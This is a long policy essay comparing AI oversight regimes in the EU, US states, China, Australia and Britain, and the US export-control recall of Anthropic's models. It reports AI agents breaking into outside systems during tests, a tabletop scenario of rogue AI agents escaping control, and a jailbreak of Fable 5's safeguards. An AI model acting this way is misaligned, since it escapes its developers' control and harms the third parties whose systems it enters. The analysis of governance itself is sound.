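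Researchers could instead test the steps that are supposed to prevent a catastrophe. They could plant known faults in a set of models, randomly assign evaluators to different pay arrangements or time limits, and count how many faults each group found. Even a well-run trial would cover only faults its designers had thought of. It could also measure the wrong thing. The second trial by Duflo and colleagues would have looked like a great success if they had counted only inspections and citations.

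### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Governments and research institutes have also held tabletop exercises, in which people play officials in an invented crisis. The US federal government held its first AI security exercise with companies in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different response from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

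*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

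In the second half of the exercise, a rival published an open-weight model that was just as capable and had few safeguards. The officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer. Afterwards, they wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for declaring an emergency, and they wanted their own technical staff to evaluate models.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme scenario that RAND ran four times in the United States. The two-hour game is designed for 10 to 16 players, who advised the president during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading through computer networks worldwide. Players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and the responses to a Chinese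 attack and a rogue AI were incompatible. Players said the government had no plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. Many thought that by this stage an effective response might be nearly impossible.

Another RAND exercise concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Officials who think time is shortest may therefore press hardest against legal limits on emergency powers.

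These exercises can reveal that officials do not know who should act, or what they would need to know first, but they cannot show that a particular rule would help. The organisers write the crisis, the players risk nothing, and almost anyone who has just been surprised will ask for a better plan. There is also no comparison group, since the four Robot Insurgency runs put different people through the same scenario.

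Organisers of scenario exercises could add a randomised trial with fairly little extra effort. RAND's Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. In a similar series, organisers could randomly choose half the groups to receive written thresholds for declaring an emergency and a list of who may order which actions. Observers could then record how long each group took to reach a decision.

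## AI regulators created by law

The officials in the European exercises had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Actual European Union officials now have a legal right to demand answers, and several American states require developers to report some things without being asked. The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and China have all enacted rules that cover powerful AI models, though New York's take effect only on 1 January 2027. Australia and the United Kingdom have proposals. None of the enacted rules requires a developer to get permission before training a model, and only China's require some companies to wait for clearance before offering one to the public.

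### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but, as Tech Policy Press notes, the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers meant to escalate. The office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, then require the developer to make changes, which in the extreme case means restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it.

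Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover back all three powers (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company can also be fined simply for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

When the office evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules, lets it demand the model's weights, source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The office can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This should make it harder for a company to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them, although it will not stop a model from recognising a test by itself.

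The Commission chooses any outside experts who test a model on its behalf, and must consider whether they had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This avoids the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, where factories picked their own auditors. But Christoph says few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and many of the qualified ones have probably worked with a developer recently. The Commission may therefore have to choose between independent experts and those who know the models well.

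The office also has few staff. In July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission is hiring, so it may be moving in that direction. The Commission has also given the office more to do, including supervising chatbots and other products that a developer builds on its own model.

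A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert, which can lead to an evaluation. The rules on the panel, published on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority for an alert, so a lone specialist who sees a danger has to persuade colleagues from other fields first. The specialist could still write to the office informally, but an alert has more force.

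### Four months of questions

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional safety duties. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), which is nearly one company for each member of the evaluation unit.

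OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most questions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission about the break-ins before they told the public, according to Euronext.

The Commission's language then became tougher. On 11 September a spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By mid-October the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough, and had formally asked them about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it sent further questions about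 how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The Commission can ask questions without opening the formal proceedings that lead to a fine, although some news reports call its questions an investigation. By late November, it had not disclosed opening any such proceedings or using its power to evaluate or restrict a model. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, it was still trying to find out how many incidents there had been.

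The office may be slow for reasons other than timidity. It had no powers when the incidents happened, and by beginning with questions it is following Ayres and Braithwaite's advice. The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, suggests how long the later steps could take. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining powers over the largest platforms, and issued its first fine in that case, of €120 million, two years later.

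### Training and internal use

The office can find out about a model before the developer finishes it. Developers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a developer's legal duties for a model start with the pre-training run. The office could therefore ask for safety documents during training. But the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply after giving notice.

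It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, and the objections to them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, thinks the exemption ends with any deployment, including internal deployment. On that view, the Act would also apply if a company ran a model in California and its staff in Dublin used the output.

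The dispute affects the office's first big case, because both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The companies could argue that a test still counts as a test when it goes wrong. The Commission could reply that breaking into someone else's computers is not a development activity in any ordinary sense. It has a further argument against OpenAI if either of the models was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market.

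Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest powers concern the market. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's published text, lets it require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. None of these measures would obviously stop a company in Texas from training a model or using one for its own research. The office could demand safety measures and fine the company for refusing, but the training could continue in the meantime.

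### How quickly the EU could stop a release

The Commission ordinarily needs a good deal of evidence before it intervenes. Before ordering safety measures because of systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. To impose a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine under Article 101 of the Act.

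The procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates to 10 August, also let the Commission act faster. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This is the only power in the Western laws covered here that could stop a dangerous open-weight release before it happened.

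The Commission can use this power only if it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that there is enough evidence to establish a breach unless the developer can rebut it. It could not use the power against a developer that had followed every rule, however dangerous the model. This may not matter much in practice, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a developer about to publish a dangerous model would probably have failed to do so. A company might also argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power through procedural rules.

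The order's limited geographic reach is a bigger problem. The order would keep a hosted model away from European customers, which is most of what the EU would want. But if a company published the weights in the United States, people in Europe could obtain a copy within hours despite the Commission's order. The threat of losing European sales might persuade a large company not to publish, but it would have little effect on a company with no European business.

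### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. California's law is therefore clearer than the EU's about internal deployment, but officials see only summaries of the developers' own assessments.

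Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The Act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers must publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

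The new office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. Registration identifies the developers to the office but does not involve approving any model. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week after the portal opened and was still hiring for it. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers also pay for the state's oversight through compulsory assessments.

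Illinois has enacted a third law of this type. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These penalties are far smaller than the EU's. The $1.5 billion fine in the earlier example is 1,500 times New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation. At the same 20% chance of detection, a $1 million penalty deters only violations worth less than $200,000 to the company. Bad publicity and the risk of private lawsuits may well matter more to developers than the penalty.

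The definition of a critical incident is a more serious weakness. Under both the RAISE Act and California's definition, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A company whose weights were stolen would therefore have no duty under these provisions to report the theft until somebody was hurt, by which time the thief could have made many copies. The EU's code of practice asks companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not it has injured anyone.

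Probably neither state's law would have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. Reportable incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in happened during such a test.

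### The Californian bill that required an off switch

California nearly enacted a much stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the model completely and a written plan setting out when it would do so. Developers would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction.

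The final bill's shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Earlier drafts had alarmed supporters of open-weight models, since developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The narrower duty was workable, but it would have done nothing about weights already published. The bill's main safeguard for open-weight models was its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

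Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report led to SB 53.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul had the ban removed from the final law in negotiations and the maximum penalties cut by 90%. Both states considered a rule that could have stopped a release before any harm, but enacted disclosure requirements instead.

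### China's filing system

China regulates public AI services under rules that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued with other agencies in 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its model before offering it to the public. Officials can ask for changes or refuse to accept the filing, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

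This is the closest that any of these jurisdictions comes to prior approval, but the tests concentrate on whether a chatbot will produce prohibited content, particularly political content. A model could pass them and still help someone break into a bank. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover internal deployment. They were written for online services and do not suit the publication of weights well, even though Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

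China's system shows that a government can review many models before release without stopping its industry from competing. It is much weaker evidence about whether a review for catastrophic risks would be as quick, because checking a model's answers to a list of forbidden questions is far easier than finding out what an expert could do with the model.

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023, and the government is still working on it.

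### Proposals in Australia and Britain

In November, the Australian government proposed a regulator for frontier developers, after an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics in June and read files that were not public. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026), companies would have six duties, including keeping safeguards in place while they build a model, allowing independent evaluations and reporting incidents rapidly. The government is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent certain harms. It has not announced the size of the penalties, and parliament has not enacted any of the proposals.

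The duty to maintain safeguards during development would close a gap that may exist in the EU's rules. But the plan the government has described so far does not include approval before training or release.

The British government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer whose model an energy company or data centre relied on. The UK's AI Security Institute can already test models when companies agree, so a legal power to test without their consent would be a substantial addition.

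Smith, who opposes the clause, complains that the government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, giving parliament very little time to examine it. This criticism is fair, given how much discretion the power allows. Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The UK had no law like the AI Act, so its 7% must have other causes, which probably explain much of the EU's figure too. The AI Act itself may have delayed or prevented few releases so far, though the office has hardly begun to enforce it.

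### The powers compared

The table applies the five functions of an oversight institution to each body. It leaves out Illinois, whose law follows the same general approach as California's.

| Body and status | See | Judge | Permit | Stop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (law, enforceable since August 2026) | Compulsory notices, documents and model access | 36-person evaluation unit, 60 outside scientists | No | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or block a release in urgent cases | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; court can change a fine |
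| California, SB 53 (law, in force) | Published frameworks, internal-risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Emergency services office reads reports but cannot test models | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (law, in force from January 2027) | Registration, published reports, incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the financial regulator | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
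| China, filing rules (in force) | Security assessment of public services | Mainly tests for banned content | Yes, for many public services | Can suspend a service | Penalties under several laws |
| Australia (proposed) | Rapid incident reports, independent evaluations | New regulator with the AI Safety Institute | Not proposed | Not yet specified | Penalties not announced |
| United Kingdom (proposed) | Inspection | Government tests, or tests that it orders | Not proposed | Possibly, through sanctions | Sanctions for refusing |

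Every regulator has some means of seeing what developers do, but few could judge it well. The EU has the best legal access, but its evaluation unit is small compared with the companies it oversees. New York's teams are still being set up.

Few of the laws hold officials accountable for failing to act. A European company can challenge a fine in court, and the Commission must issue a formal decision if it drops a case it has opened. But if the office sees a warning and never opens a case, the procedural rules do not require it to record why. Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted enforcers to record such reasons.

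### Whether disclosure comes too late

Supporters of the American laws see disclosure as a foundation for stronger powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the "evidence dilemma" that the UN's scientific panel also describes, because the law generates evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to publish these, and gives the government a basis for checking their claims. AEI similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

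Detailed safety rules written in 2023 would probably have relied on pretraining computation and would already be out of date. Disclosure gives the authorities something to enforce, because a company that publishes a safety framework and ignores it may have made a false statement. Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53 is insufficient and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Some of those involved have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the reports, which is unsurprising in such a small field.

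Critics reply that information is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. New York's 72-hour deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but both begin after the incident. Policymakers must also wait for the broader evidence that supporters hope for, since New York's office will not publish its first annual report until 2028. If a developer publishes dangerous weights in 2027, a well-documented account of the mistake will not recover them, though it might improve the next law.

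A second criticism is that regulators may learn very little from what companies say about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. They accept that the EU needs information, but want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

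SB 53's supporters are right about correctable risks. If a hosted model gives bad medical advice, a report within 15 days lets the developer fix it and other developers check for the same fault. For irreversible harms, the critics have the better argument, and supporters have not shown how a report could prevent one. A report could do that only if it described the danger before the model was released and somebody had the power to act on it.

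In the EU, when a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model, and if the tests reveal a serious danger, it can order the developer to act. Regulators in California and New York cannot take these steps. If a developer reported in its quarterly summary to California's Office of Emergency Services that its newest model could escape the company's control, the office could ask questions and warn other agencies, but SB 53 would not let it order the company to stop using the model.

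## United States: federal intervention without a licensing law

Officials in California cannot order a developer to stop using a dangerous model. In June 2026, the US federal government used an export statute to make a developer withdraw two models worldwide within hours, although Congress had passed no law on licensing frontier AI.

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule this out. Anthropic had announced in April that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials disagreed about how to respond. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove that models were safe before release, as drug companies must. The president chose a voluntary scheme instead.

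Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order never defines these partners or specifies when everyone else may have the model. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, which Trump rejected over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

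Section 3(c) of the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. The order also selects models only by their hacking abilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

### How an export law became a recall power

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding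 it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The Commerce Department normally controls exports through published lists and rules, but it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in private. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Under another rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's order therefore covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some who might have helped fix the problem.

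Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The recall was worldwide partly because of how Anthropic handled its accounts; a developer that verified every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans. An export order is also a poor way to deal with an AI agent that is escaping human control, because the danger would be the same whoever was using it.

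### Evidence, reasons and appeal

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. The public learned the letter's contents from journalists who had obtained copies. Lutnick wrote that officials saw a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how they might use them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

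The order applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the department that had issued the order would decide the application. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review, which makes a court challenge harder. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

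Other departments had no formal say either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

### How the order ended

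The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a named group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests models, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

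AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) quotes Lutnick's broader account of the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. The last commitment extended beyond the two models that the order covered. Neither side published a test that developers could use to check whether their own safeguards would be sufficient.

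### Was the stop justified?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, defended the order as a reluctant last resort. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that someone could use the jailbreak to make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If that is right, the government had tried a milder step first, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Kessler denied a *Wall Street Journal* report that the department had acted on concerns Amazon's chief executive raised with the White House, and said it had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

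Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, arguing that officials who fear an irreversible transfer should stop it first and settle the technical arguments later. That is reasonable for a suspension of a few days.

Anthropic replied that stopping Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, as could every other model Anthropic tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only what Amazon had reported, so they could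 not show what a more determined attacker might have got from Fable 5 with a better version of the same technique.

The more of the damage attackers could do with other models, the more evidence the government needed to justify the stop. The earlier illustrative figures were a possible loss of $10 billion and a cost of $10 million for each day offline. On those figures, an 18-day stop costs $180 million and is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1.8%. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the damage with other models, the stop prevents only a tenth of the loss, and the chance of harm has to be above 18%.

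Organisations in allied countries also lost access to Mythos without warning. They had been using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, as saying that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that such controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. If many buyers moved to Chinese open-weight models, the United States would have less control over dangerous uses than before.

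Critics on the right and left reached similar conclusions for different reasons. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, objects that all software has flaws that need patching and asks whether the government can now switch off a model whenever somebody finds one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same, but mainly warns that a president could use a secret power to punish enemies or give a favoured company an advantage.

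That concern has some basis here. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order when it came, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove the order was retaliation, and the quick settlement is some evidence against it. But published criteria would have let outsiders check whether the department was treating Anthropic like any other developer.

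The government may also have contradicted itself. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Amazon's discovery could be a good reason for officials to change their minds three days later, but without a published explanation, a developer cannot tell how much protection a government test gives it.

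### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

The intervention immediately affected other companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

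No law obliged OpenAI to wait those 12 days. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in the June order. This is the kind of credible threat that Ayres and Braithwaite describe, but with few of the limits they wanted. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name, and that seems accurate for the largest American developers, though a smaller company might not know that it was expected to ask.

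Agencies had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). They reportedly finished it in early August, but the White House did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

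There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that does not justify hiding who decides, how long the decision may take or how a company can appeal. The Brennan Center also asks what happens if officials have not finished after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree. In principle the developer could go ahead, but few would risk it after June.

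The agencies may also lack the staff for this work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for setting up the tests, has lost a third of its staff under this administration.

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Despite its name, the accord is not limited to AI that surpasses humans. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order from the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

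The White House set the first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to choose their auditors. Letting companies hire their own auditors repeats the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat, unless the standards add random checks or a common fund. The auditors could still be useful if they reported to the government as well as to the companies.

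### Could the president require approval without Congress?

A president needs a statute to impose a licensing requirement on private companies. The June executive order did not invoke one, and according to Just Security, courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme that lacked statutory authority. Without a new law, a licensing requirement would therefore depend on whether export law already gives the government this power.

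Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Members of the House asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that this section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The second ground is a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use this regulation for a worldwide restriction on every foreign person.

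The harder problem is whether using a hosted model is an export at all. A user in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but the weights never leave those computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

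The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export under the regulations, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It would therefore be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

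Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that particular answers from a model, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole.

Recent Supreme Court decisions also make it harder to build a general licensing system from export law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Judges may be more cautious about overruling the government on national security, and no court has decided whether export law can support a general licensing system for AI. Lutnick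 withdrew the order, leaving Legion LegalTech's lawsuit with little to stop, so that case may not settle the question.

Even with a new statute, an agency would have to write detailed rules about which models need approval and on what evidence, and developers could challenge any rule that went beyond the statute. This is probably a larger obstacle to a system of prior approval than free-speech law is, though the reverse would be true for a rule that classified AI research as secret.

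### Free speech and published weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are most suspicious of "prior restraints", which forbid speech before it occurs. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who wants lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are forms of protected expression. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a dispute over export controls, gives this some support. A federal appeal court held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding.

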